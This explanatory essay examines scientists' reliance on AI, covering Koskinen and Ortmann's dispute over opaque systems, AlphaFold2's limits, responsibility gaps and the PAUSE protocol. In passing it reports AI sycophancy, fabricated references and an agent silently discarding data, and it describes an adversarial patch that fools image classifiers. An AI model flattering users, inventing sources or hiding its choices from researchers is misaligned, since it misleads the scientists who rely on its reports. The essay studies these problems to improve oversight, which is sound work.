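# Epistemic dependence on AI in scientific research: should AI question, advise or act on its own?

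## What epistemic dependence is, and three roles for AI in research

Epistemic dependence is reliance on another person or system for a belief whose grounds one cannot check. A patient depends on a cardiologist, who depends in turn on the chemists and statisticians who tested the drug she prescribes. Researchers also depend on others for most of what they know. They cite experiments they have not repeated and trust instruments they could not build. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many have also come to rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature and write code, and more recently to propose hypotheses and run whole studies. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, cites a count of about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences for 2025, over a quarter more than the year before.

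Opinions differ widely on what part AI should have in scientific research. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) take a position between two common extremes, automating research as far as possible and giving AI little or no place in it. Both camps can appeal to the fact that scientists already depend on claims they cannot check. Supporters of automation can argue that trusting a machine may therefore be nothing new, while opponents can reply that the older kind of trust may have worked only because it was placed in people. Judging either argument requires an account of how dependence worked in science before AI.

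### Hardwig's argument

The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with beliefs for which he had no evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car had a faulty carburettor and that relativity physics is correct. He could imagine gathering the evidence for one such belief but not for all of them, and he doubted that he had the mathematical ability to succeed at all with relativity.

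Hardwig argued that a belief held on an expert's word can still be rational. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a claim *p* and a layperson, B, does not. B's belief in *p* is rational when B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. B's reasons are that A has the training, has carried out the inquiry and is honest. These are not evidence for *p*, because the case for *p* is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before, and because a chain of such appeals must end with somebody who holds the evidence itself. Hardwig maintained that B can have such reasons even if B could never conduct the inquiry, assess its merits or follow it. He thought it absurd to hold that only first-hand evidence makes a belief rational, because the members of a culture would then become less rational as the culture's knowledge grew.

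Hardwig argued that it is sometimes irrational for B to think for himself. He accepted that a person can read up on a few chosen subjects, but held that anyone who tried to do this for every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than a person who deferred to experts. If B asks a second expert about A, he then depends on that expert too. B can raise objections, and some may be good, but it takes A's expertise to tell whether they succeed. Hardwig allowed an exception where B has grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He also granted that deference sometimes leads to false beliefs, and that it gives no guidance where the best experts disagree.

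Dependence affects experts as well as the public, as Hardwig's main example shows. In 1983 *Physical Review Letters* published a short article with 99 authors on the production of charmed particles, short-lived particles that contain a charm quark. William Bugg, a physicist on the team, described the work to Hardwig. People spent about 50 person-years making equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charm. One of those groups, with 40 physicists and technicians, needed about 60 person-years for its third of the data.

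Many of the 99 authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own article. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes in theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. A longer life would not have helped a physicist working alone, because Bugg expected a better technique to supersede the measurement within three years.

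Hardwig then reduced the pattern to a small network. A knows *m*, and B knows *n*. C trusts A for *m* and works out that *o* follows from it. D trusts B for *n* and C for *o*, and works out that *p* follows from both. E trusts D for *p*. If there is no other way to reach *p*, and nobody holds all the evidence, does anyone know *p*? Hardwig offered two answers and left the choice to the reader. Perhaps D and E know *p* vicariously, without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it. Or perhaps no individual knows *p*, and only the community of five does. He thought the second answer might be easier to accept, since it preserves the old idea that a knower understands what it knows.

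That choice matters more once the network includes an AI system. In the physics team, someone held each piece of the evidence, and the others could question that person. Philosophers disagree about whether Hardwig's argument still works when nobody holds the grounds for an AI system's claims.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Hardwig himself noticed a gap in the argument. Suppose a physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He checks the physicist's credentials and finds them unsurpassed, but he has no idea what a quark is. If he knows this claim at all, he knows it without understanding it.

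In research, understanding a result means grasping why it holds well enough to explain, contest and extend it, which is more than knowing that it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Understanding* (2021) illustrates the difference with the tides. A person who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity makes the tides rise and fall now knows the cause. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard points out that she would normally keep asking questions, because she does not yet see how the cause produces the effect. Several philosophers describe what she lacks as a set of abilities. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one he has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Alison Hills calls this "cognitive control". It lets a person work with the relation between cause and effect and draw new inferences from it, which someone who has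 only accepted the explanation on trust cannot do.

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can pass understanding to another. Telling someone that the next train leaves at 4:15 is enough for them to know it, but students who hear a teacher explain how type 2 diabetes works may not come to understand it as she does. Stephen Grimm counters that a latecomer who says "traffic" seems to pass on an understanding of the delay as directly as any timetable fact. Both sides can be right about their own examples. "Traffic" is enough because the listener already knows how roads and appointments work, and listeners rarely have that much background for a new research result. Whether an AI's explanation produces understanding therefore depends on the reader's background as well as the explanation's quality. A specialist may come to understand a result from a paragraph that teaches a newcomer only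 that the result is true.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Many think they know how a helicopter stays in the air until someone asks them to explain it. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) reports Messeri and Crockett's worry that AI-assisted science will produce such "illusions of understanding".

### Relying on AI too much or too little

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise papers and write computer code. An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that splits a goal into steps and carries them out with tools such as search engines, analysis software or laboratory robots.

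In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) describes science as a network much like Hardwig's, with people, instruments and now AI as its nodes. Every node makes mistakes. A researcher who trusts all the others brings their mistakes into her own work, but if she checks everything, she loses the benefit of dividing the labour. Research on automation calls the balance between the two "appropriate reliance", meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. Trust that falls short of this is called "under-reliance".

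Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or delegating a task to the AI when that is inappropriate. Wrong output can be common and hard to spot. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature, which found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated. In *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, the biomedical engineer Alison Noble (2026) warns that wrong conclusions are easier to accept because AI models are opaque, especially when those conclusions agree with the researcher's own hypothesis.

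However, a reader can judge well and still accept an error. Kubsch measures trust against the evidence a reader has, so she judges well if she believes a false claim that nothing she knew gave her reason to doubt. Someone who believes a true claim because it sounded confident has judged badly. An experiment that only counts accepted errors will score these two people the other way round.

Delegating work to an AI can be inappropriate even when every answer is correct. A doctoral student who has an AI do each analysis may hand in a thesis without mistakes and graduate unable to analyse data. This is called deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a system does the task. Jedlička thinks the danger is mainly to junior scientists, because much of what they learn from doing routine work is judgment that nobody has managed to write down.

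### Three roles and one slow cell culture

An AI system can take one of three roles in a research project. As a *questioner*, it asks questions and raises objections, and the researcher supplies the answers. As an *adviser*, it proposes hypotheses, methods or readings of the data, and the researcher decides what to pursue. As an *autonomous researcher*, it chooses and carries out the steps of a study, with few or no human decisions between them.

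Suppose a biologist keeps a line of human cells that normally doubles in number every 24 hours, then finds that doubling takes 36. The laboratory has opened a new batch of serum (a calf-blood supplement the cells need to grow), moved some flasks to another incubator, and kept this line dividing for longer than usual. The cells may also have picked up mycoplasma, tiny bacteria that can slow growth without clouding the liquid the cells grow in.

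An AI that questions asks her when the slowdown began, whether every flask shows it, what the slow flasks have in common, and what result would persuade her that the serum is not to blame. It offers no explanation of its own. Her notebook shows that only the flasks on new serum have slowed. She divides one batch of cells between old and new serum in the same incubator, and after four days the cells in new serum have again grown more slowly. She formed the hypothesis, designed the test and interpreted the result herself, and when a colleague suspects the incubator, she can explain why it cannot be the cause. But questions can only draw out what she already knows or can look up. If she has never heard of mycoplasma, open questions may not lead her to it, and an AI that asks "Have you tested for mycoplasma?" is already partly giving advice.

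An AI adviser reads a researcher's notes and the relevant papers, then returns a ranked list of four possible causes of the problem in her cell culture, with a test for each. She tests for mycoplasma first, although it is third on the list, because the test is cheap and an infection would threaten every other culture in the room. The result is negative, so she runs the serum comparison next and finds the cause. She can explain why the comparison supports her conclusion, but she is less able to say why the AI listed those four causes or whether it should have included a fifth.

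In the autonomous version, she gives an agent access to the laboratory's records and to a robot that handles cell cultures, and tells it to find the cause and restore growth. Over a weekend, the agent sets up several hundred small cultures with different combinations of serum, incubator and additives. It discards some as faulty, analyses the rest, and reports that the new serum contains too little of one growth factor. With that factor added, the cells double in 24 hours again. She chose the goal, and she decides whether to accept the report. Jedlička similarly describes the human role as largely setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. She can confirm that the cells have recovered, but unless she works through the record, she cannot tell why the agent discarded some cultures or whether its conclusion would hold if she included them.

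The missing cultures in the weekend study are a difficulty for Noble's proposal that AI may assist with the "doing" of science while humans remain responsible for the thinking. When the agent discarded faulty cultures, a task that looks like "doing", it also judged what counts as evidence.

### Who decides and who understands

Human control and human understanding can vary independently, although the roles described so far make them seem to shrink together. In one variation of the example, the adviser suggests an additive that has rescued similar cultures. The biologist weighs the suggestion and tries it, and the cells recover, but nobody in the laboratory can say why. She understands very little, even though she made every decision. In another, she spends the week after the weekend study working through the agent's record. She returns the discarded cultures to the analysis, repeats the decisive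 comparison by hand, and correctly predicts how a different cell line will respond to the same serum. She passes the mechanic's test despite having made almost none of the decisions in the study.

Heidari and Mohseni likewise treat human direction and human understanding as separate requirements. They divide understanding into three abilities: the ability to explain a claim, the ability to challenge and if necessary reject it, and the community's ability to keep its skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system. After her week with the record, the biologist can explain the serum result and defend it. If her laboratory always worked this way, it could still lose the third ability, because nobody there would have designed an experiment for years.

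The two scales are separate, but they affect each other. A researcher who chooses each step of a study learns the reasons for it as she goes, whereas one who receives a finished report has to reconstruct them, and find the time for it when the problem already seems solved. She can still become well informed by reading the agent's record, but in a busy laboratory she has little encouragement to do so.

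A role describes a particular use of a system, not the product itself. The same language model can question the biologist one day, list causes for her the next and, once it has tools, run the cultures itself. Jedlička places assistants, which respond to requests, and agents, which pursue longer tasks, on a continuum of autonomy. He names ChatGPT Deep Research among the products that people call assistants although they already work partly as agents. A researcher can change the system's role just by saying yes when it offers to run the analysis. Readers cannot tell which role the AI had from a methods section that names the model but leaves out who chose each step.

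## Is relying on an AI like relying on a colleague? The dispute between Koskinen and Ortmann

Hardwig's physicists could question whoever held a given piece of the evidence. Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, argued in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023) that where scientists rely on opaque AI, there may be no such person. Social epistemology is the study of how people come to know things through one another. Koskinen claims that philosophers' best account of how scientists can depend on each other and still produce knowledge does not cover what many scientists now do, though she does not tell them to stop using AI. The philosopher Jakob Ortmann has replied that dependence on AI raises no new problem.

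### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen begins with a position that many philosophers have taken since Hardwig, which she calls the "necessary trust view". On this view, scientists can work together only if they trust one another, because they cannot check everything their colleagues do. Koskinen follows the philosopher Annette Baier in distinguishing trust from mere reliance. A person we trust can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on, such as a rope, can only disappoint us. A scientist who invents data, for example, betrays the colleagues who used the data in their own work. Trust of this kind makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility for their actions.

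Scientists have grounds for trusting each other. They train newcomers, review each other's papers and expect colleagues to document their work so that others can check it. But these controls also depend on trust, since an editor has to trust that the reviewer read the paper carefully. Scientists also have to trust each other's choices, not only their facts. For example, someone who screens tissue samples for cancer must decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer tumours. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt points out that collaborators have to trust one another to make such decisions acceptably.

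Instruments once fit this picture. A biologist who cannot explain how her microscope works can rely on it because she trusts its makers, who can explain it. Koskinen summarizes the accepted rule as saying that a scientist may rely on an instrument she does not understand as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it.

She argues that many AI systems break this rule, drawing on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's account of opacity. A process is opaque to people who do not know everything relevant about how it works. Usually they could learn, but the process is *essentially* opaque to them if, given the kind of beings they are, they could never know all of it. Humphreys thought that computer simulations had already become too fast and complex for any human to follow, and Koskinen says the same of machine-learning systems, which are black boxes even to their developers.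 If nobody can fully grasp how such a system reaches its results, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it. A scientist who uses the system therefore depends on it as she would on a colleague whose work she cannot check, but without a person she can trust.

One of Koskinen's examples is a sticker designed by the computer scientist Tom Brown and his colleagues. The small, round, brightly coloured patch makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else is in it. It is not entirely clear why the patch works. Developers can now guard against it, but they know about it only because someone attacked the classifiers. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but Koskinen worries about mistakes that are just as bad and harder to see.

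The philosopher Eamon Duede holds that an AI's opacity does no harm when the AI only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it by other means. Koskinen agrees, and objects only when the AI's output is part of the justification. Her argument therefore applies to an autonomous AI researcher whose own analysis is the evidence for its conclusion, but largely not to an AI adviser whose suggestions researchers test independently.

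### The ways out she considers

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on a computation they cannot follow if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results, a view they call "computational reliabilism". The evidence can include validation against known cases, checks that small changes in the assumptions do not greatly change the result, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, adds that the theory allows occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. Koskinen thinks the theory describes scientists' practice well, but she rejects it as a solution because it does not distinguish trust from reliance or address who is responsible.

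Explainable AI is another candidate. Developers can build a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and use it to explain the results, but the explanation may not match how the opaque system reached them. They can also make the original system more transparent, but this may make it less useful.

Koskinen then asks whether a scientist and her AI could count as a single agent, with the human taking responsibility for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow people and instruments to combine in this way, provided that the person can respond when something goes wrong, which the user of an opaque classifier often cannot do. Andy Clark drops this condition because people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen answers that science does not accept what goes on in someone's head as a justification. Historians, for instance, question recollections before accepting them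 as evidence. A researcher must support a claim with reasons that others can examine, however she arrived at it, and there may be no such independent reasons for a claim that comes from an opaque AI.

The remaining option is to say that only the human is an agent. Ronald Giere took this view of the Hubble space telescope. He thought the whole network of instruments, computers and people produces the knowledge, but only the people are agents, because only they can deserve praise or blame. This view worked for Hubble because it was always somebody's job to understand the equipment and keep it working. Nobody can fully do that job for an opaque AI, so the AI ends up in a position that only colleagues used to hold. Koskinen calls it an epistemic "quasi-agent". This label doesn't solve the problem that scientists depend on the AI as they do on a colleague but cannot trust it as one.

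Uwe Peters (2024) objected early, defending the existing account in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, and Koskinen replied. In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters argued that developers can be epistemically responsible for systems they cannot see into, and that explainable AI can give public reasons for a system's outputs. This is partly right, since a developer can answer for the training data and for faults it knew about, just as a drug company answers for a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. But the developer still cannot tell a scientist why the system gave her a particular result.

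### Ortmann's reply and a predicted protein

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) argues that scientists need an opaque system to be reliable, but that nobody has to understand it. He requires that researchers have compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the context where they use it, and that the people who tested it be trustworthy and have tested it adequately.

His counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, DeepMind's AI system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 it came close to experimental accuracy on most of the structures in CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Biologists adopted it quickly. *Scientific slop* counts nearly 50,000 citations and observes that no ethics panel asked whether predicting protein structures should remain a human task.

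Suppose a biochemist studies a bacterial enzyme that destroys an antibiotic. Nobody has measured the enzyme's structure, so she downloads AlphaFold2's prediction, which shows a pocket where the antibiotic might fit and gives high confidence for that region. She replaces one amino acid in the wall of the pocket and finds that the altered enzyme no longer destroys the antibiotic. A second test shows that the enzyme still folds normally, so misfolding does not explain the result. She used the prediction to choose which amino acid to replace, but her evidence that this amino acid matters comes from the two tests, and it would be just as good if the prediction had been a lucky guess. Koskinen and Ortmann can both accept this use of AlphaFold2.

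She then uses the prediction in another way, as part of her evidence. Using a program that fits drugs into protein structures, she finds that a newer antibiotic is too large for the pocket, and she reports that the enzyme cannot destroy it. If AlphaFold2 has put one amino acid slightly in the wrong place, her conclusion may be false. Koskinen would call her reliance blind, because nobody at DeepMind can explain why the network put the amino acid there.

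By Ortmann's standard, she should look at how AlphaFold has performed in tests. Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, reports that a team including Terwilliger of the New Mexico Consortium compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data. Even the highest-confidence predictions had about twice the errors of high-quality experimental structures. About 10% of them had very substantial errors, which made the affected parts unusable for detailed work such as drug discovery. The predictions also don't account for ligands, molecules that bind to a protein, as the antibiotic does. The prediction was good enough to help her choose an amino acid to alter but too uncertain to rule out a drug, so she should test the enzyme and the new antibiotic together in a tube.

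Ortmann's argument is more convincing in this case. We can distinguish the careful use of AlphaFold2 from the careless one by asking what the tests have established, but not by asking who understands the model, since nobody fully understands it in either experiment. Koskinen's distinction between suggesting a claim and justifying it also separates the two uses, but it would not tell the biochemist how far she can rely on the prediction once she uses it as evidence.

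Ortmann's account still requires trust. The biochemist has to trust that the CASP organisers kept the answers secret and that Terwilliger's team reported its comparisons honestly. If they cheated, they betrayed her in Baier's sense. But on Ortmann's account, the people she trusts must be able to answer for the quality of the tests rather than the inner workings of the system. Koskinen could accept that as a revision of the necessary trust view, though it would mean giving up the rule that somebody must understand the instrument.

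Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new and cannot be reduced to those for relying on instruments or experts. One practical difference from instruments is how users learn a system's limits. A microscopist can use the theory of optics to work out in advance which objects will be too small to see, but users of AlphaFold2 have to find many of its limits by comparing predictions with experiments. Its confidence scores are also less dependable for assemblies of several protein chains than for single chains. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, describes the characteristic errors of generative AI as superficially plausible. Such errors are hardest to spot when nobody knows enough about the subject to find them odd,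 which is often when a prediction would be most useful.

AlphaFold2 is also an unusually favourable case for Ortmann, because it does one task and experimenters can check its answers by measurement. The agent that ran the weekend study of slow-growing cells did many tasks, including deciding which cultures were faulty. Ortmann's conditions require someone to have tested how well it makes that decision with similar cells and equipment, and a good average score on other laboratory problems would not be enough.

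### Knowledge without anyone to ask

Heidari and Mohseni answered Ortmann in October 2026, as part of their case that human understanding is one of the aims of science. They grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but object that when scientists depend on an AI whose output no human understands, the community as a whole lacks understanding. When scientists depend on a human expert, a member of the community still has that understanding, and others can question and contradict that person and hold them to account.

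If a crystallographer had measured the enzyme's structure, a sceptical colleague could ask her why she placed an amino acid where she did, and she could show him the data for that spot. Terwilliger can say how often AlphaFold's confident placements are right, but he cannot explain why the network put this amino acid where it did.

Heidari and Mohseni also consider the objection that such losses are nothing new. Most physicists could not work out the theory behind their instruments, and hardly anyone still does by hand the calculations that statistical software performs. They think AI differs in two ways. First, in the past the understanding usually passed to other people, such as specialists and toolmakers, whom scientists could still consult. Second, earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can carry out the whole research cycle, including the criticism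 by which people would otherwise find its mistakes.

Some philosophers would dispute even Ortmann's claim that scientists can gain knowledge from opaque AI. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that in high-stakes medicine, a system's opacity can undermine the knowledge doctors gain from its output, although such systems are often very reliable. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) sides with Ortmann and holds that AlphaFold does produce scientific knowledge. It uses Alexander Bird's theory that scientific knowledge need not belong to individuals, and drops the assumption that such knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. Hardwig's suggestion that knowledge can belong to a community gives less support, because he wanted the community to understand what it knows. A community that relies on AlphaFold knows many protein structures without understanding why the predictions are correct.

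Ortmann could reply that Heidari and Mohseni are answering a different question from his. He asks when scientists may rely on an opaque system, while they ask what science is for. Scientists could be entitled to rely on AlphaFold2 and still have good reason to want an explanation.

Historical cases also lend his position some support. *Starting at Go* compares AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, which predicted the orbits of the planets before Newton found the principles behind them, and to X-rays, which transformed medicine long before quantum mechanics explained them. Heidari and Mohseni themselves mention general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked. No expert had the missing explanation in any of these cases. People therefore relied on things nobody fully understood before AI existed, and a strict rule that somebody must fully understand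 the instrument would have kept early X-ray machines out of hospitals.

He could add that human experts are less transparent than the comparison assumes. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) argues that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense as AI, and sometimes to themselves. An experienced microscopist may see that cells are unhealthy without being able to explain how she knows. Koskinen answers that science still demands public reasons from her. But a published test of AlphaFold2 is also a public reason, which anyone can examine and repeat. The test supports a whole class of predictions and gives little evidence about any particular one, but doctors often have no better grounds for expecting a drug to work in a particular patient.

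This is a good defence of using AlphaFold2, but a weaker defence of the claim that nothing has changed, because Ortmann's own conditions require people who can do the testing. Terwilliger and his colleagues could find AlphaFold's errors because they had experimental data to compare its predictions with and the skill to interpret the data. If laboratories stopped training people to do this, or left the testing to other AI systems that nobody could check, no trustworthy evaluators would remain. So even someone who accepts everything Ortmann argues has a reason to preserve these skills in the community. Heidari and Mohseni also want people to be able to explain the results. To justify this, they need their further claim that understanding is valuable in itself, which Ortmann's argument about reliance neither supports nor refutes.

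### The responsibility gap

An AI's reliability also doesn't help us decide who should answer for the errors it still makes. In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) warn of a "responsibility gap". If researchers rely too heavily on AI agents, an error may do harm without any human being clearly responsible for it. They compare such researchers to people who crash a Tesla while using its driving assistance because they fell asleep when they should have been watching the road.

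Suppose the weekend study was wrong about the serum because the agent had discarded good cultures, and another laboratory wasted a year on the result. The biologist did not decide to discard the cultures. The company that built the agent knew nothing about her experiment. The agent has no career to lose, and as Heidari and Mohseni point out, a scientific community cannot sanction an AI system the way it can sanction a member.

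An obvious remedy, recommended in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, is to make the human author responsible for everything. On this view, the author should answer questions about the work, share the data and correct the record. If the agent fabricates data or plagiarises, the author is morally responsible and may be legally liable. The article addresses the objection that this is too harsh, since we do not usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's misconduct. It argues that the alternative, in which nobody is responsible, is morally indefensible.

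That reply explains why we might want someone to be responsible, but it does not show that the author could have prevented the harm. The head of a laboratory shares the blame with the student, but an agent cannot bear any blame, so all of it falls on the author by default. There can be good reasons for such a rule. Some laws make the owner of a dangerous animal pay for the damage it does even if the owner was careful, partly to discourage people from keeping one. A scientist who knows she will answer for an agent's mistakes has a similar reason to check its work or do it herself.

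According to *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, a person needs three things to be responsible for an outcome: some causal control over it, a moral or legal duty regarding it, and the capacity to be held responsible. Putting the biologist's name on the paper gives her the duty, and like any competent adult she has the capacity. Her control depends on how the study ran and how much time she has to check it. If she has the agent's full record and a free week, she can restore the discarded cultures and see whether the conclusion still holds. But if the agent ran 500 analyses and she has one afternoon to read its report, she has very little control beyond refusing to publish.

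The proposed remedies differ in how much of this control they provide. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to oversee the AI's contributions and take responsibility for their integrity. A guarantor with the right training could examine the record better than a busy author, but one who had to approve twenty studies a week would be no better placed than that author. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* also lists strict limits on automating some decisions, such as funding awards and publication approvals, which would keep a person in control of them from the start. *Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a voluntary log of the AI's part in a study. It would cover only the steps where a researcher knowingly used AI and thought its part worth recording, so it could easily miss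 an agent's decision to discard cultures if the researcher never heard about that decision.

Naming an author restores part of what Koskinen thought was missing, because readers have someone to trust, and an author who signs without checking betrays them. But naming an author cannot give readers the person Koskinen asked for, someone who fully understands the system. Ortmann's conditions are easier for an author to meet, since she can find out how others tested the system and check the steps on which her own result depends. If she has done neither, she can offer only a correction to a reader who finds a mistake.

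## Socratic dialogue: the PAUSE protocol and systems that ask questions

An author who takes responsibility for an AI's work can correct a mistake after a reader finds it, but the mistake does less damage if someone finds it before others build on the result. Several recent proposals try to catch mistakes early through Socratic dialogue, in which one party makes a claim and the other tests it with questions. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks the questions, and the person who holds the belief has to defend it, narrow it or give it up.

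The proposals differ in who asks the questions. In the PAUSE protocol, the researcher questions the AI. In the InciteResearch system, the AI questions the researcher, and in MotivGraph-SoIQ, one AI questions another. The difference matters for human understanding because a person must work out her reasons when she answers a question, but need not when she reads the outcome of a dialogue she took no part in.

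### The researcher questions the AI

Philosophers of science distinguish discovery, which produces ideas, from justification, which establishes whether they are good. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) argues that AI has sped up discovery far more than justification. In one conversation, a language model can propose a mechanism, design an experiment and write the code to analyse it, while a researcher may need days to check one assumption in the first answer.

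They call the resulting backlog "verification debt", meaning the checking that someone still has to do before researchers can rely on a contribution. Their companion paper, *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), specifies that the debt begins when researchers build on an unchecked claim, not when they merely delay checking it. A biologist whose cells have slowed down can leave an AI's guess about the serum unchecked for weeks, as long as she treats it as a guess. She incurs the debt when she designs her next experiment around it, and the debt grows with each further step that depends on the guess, even if the guess is right. Since nobody can check everything, Celik and Al-Hashimi want researchers to identify the unchecked claims that their next important decision depends on.

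Mathematicians have faced this problem across their whole field. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts while mathematicians were still examining a 166-page result it claimed on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and some later needed revision or withdrawal.

Celik and Al-Hashimi describe three ways in which a researcher's confidence can outrun her evidence. In *recursive reinforcement*, she offers a tentative idea, the AI elaborates it, and she puts the elaboration into her next prompt as if it were established. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, strengthens this loop. In *loss of provenance*, she can no longer tell what a paper reported from what she read into it or what the AI added. The most visible symptom is an invented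 reference, but it is harder to notice when a real paper is cited and nobody has checked that it supports the claim. In *miscalibrated reliance*, she relies on the AI too much or too little.

The evidence that these things happen in research is indirect. In experiments, agreeable AI answers made people more certain they were right, but those answers were advice about dealing with other people. A survey of 319 knowledge workers found that those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, but this could also be because people trust AI most on tasks that need little thought.

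Questioning every answer would ruin a brainstorm, so Celik and Al-Hashimi reserve the pause for "decision gates", the points at which a contribution takes on a new role. They name four: when the researcher picks one hypothesis from a brainstorm, first tries a method, begins to present a result as a claim, and puts that claim into something she will submit, such as a paper or thesis. She should also pause whenever several conclusions rest on one unchecked assumption, or when the AI's answer takes her outside her expertise. How deeply she investigates depends on the stakes, how well she knows the field and how easily she could reverse the decision.

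PAUSE stands for the five steps she takes at a gate. She pins down what the AI has claimed (P), asks what could count against it (A), uncovers what it assumes and which rival explanations would fit (U), scrutinises the evidence (S) and exercises her own judgement (E). Celik and Al-Hashimi illustrate these steps with a team that has asked an AI for a robot controller, the software that keeps a robot on a planned path. In a simulation the AI also wrote, the robot strays less from its path than with the existing controller. The team is considering moving to real hardware.

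The team begins by pinning down the claim. "Tracking error falls in simulation" leaves out the speeds and loads at which the robot must work. It also leaves out safety, since a robot with a low average error can still occasionally swing dangerously wide. Next the team asks what a control engineering expert would challenge, which draws its attention to how the simulation ran and to the controller used for comparison. It then looks for assumptions and finds two that had gone unnoticed. Nobody had compared the AI's model of sensor noise with measurements from the real sensors, or tuned the old controller as carefully as the new one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from an unfair comparison.

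The team then checks the noise model against sensor measurements, reruns the simulations and schedules hardware tests across the full range of speeds and loads. It has not yet repeated the comparison with a properly tuned old controller.

The last step has four possible outcomes. The researcher can *accept* a contribution if she judges it well enough supported for a stated use, so an idea accepted for discussion is not necessarily fit to publish. She can *revise* it by changing its scope or assumptions, then examine it again. If she *rejects* it, she records why, so that it isn't reintroduced unnoticed. If she *defers*, she states what evidence is missing and when to look again. The robot team defers, recording the missing comparison and noting which scheduled test bears on performance and which on safety. It can still run those tests because it has deferred only the claim that the controller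 is ready for use.

The AI here is an adviser, in the terms used for the slow cell culture. It proposes, and the humans ask the questions. They also have to find most of the answers, because Celik and Al-Hashimi do not count an AI's defence of its own claim, or agreement among several AI models, as a check. This is slow, but afterwards the team can explain why the controller is not ready and what would change their minds. The protocol works less well for people who do not know what to ask. Someone who has never tuned a controller may not suspect that the comparison was unfair. Celik and Al-Hashimi recognise this difficulty for early-career researchers, who may still be acquiring the knowledge they need to spot a poor answer.

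A notebook is enough for one decision. For a larger project, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a shared map, which they call a "topology", of the questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. Each entry shows whether a person or an AI contributed it and whether anyone has checked it, and arrows show what depends on what. If the real sensors turn out noisier than the model assumed, the team can follow the arrows and reopen every claim that used the simulation. The map also exposes circular support, where several claims back each other up but none has been tested independently. Like a voluntary log of AI use, the map covers only contributions that somebody has made explicit.

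### The AI questions the researcher

PAUSE starts from an AI's proposal. In *More Than Can Be Said*, Yu and Qiu (2026) present InciteResearch, which they built for an earlier stage, when a researcher feels that something in her field is wrong but cannot yet say what to investigate.

The system begins with a question concrete enough to remind her of a particular paper or type of method. Its instructions rule out abstract questions such as "what is your insight?". If she names a specific dissatisfaction, it asks about the causes. If she is vague, it tries another angle, and if she mentions limited resources, it asks about those. After two rounds, it writes a profile covering what bothers her, why it matters, her constraints, the kind of work she likes, and a sharper version of her topic.

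From then on the system works alone. It lists assumptions that the field takes for granted and rates each for feasibility, $\phi$ (whether there is a practical way around the assumption), and novelty, $\nu$ (whether dropping it would open up unexplored solutions). It picks the assumption with the highest product $\phi\cdot\nu$. For example, an assumption rated 0.6 on both beats one rated 0.9 and 0.3 (0.36 versus 0.27). The system then restates the problem without that assumption and derives a claim, testable predictions and a method, in that order, so that it does not invent a justification for a method it has already chosen. Finally, it looks for simpler methods, superfluous parts and counterexamples.

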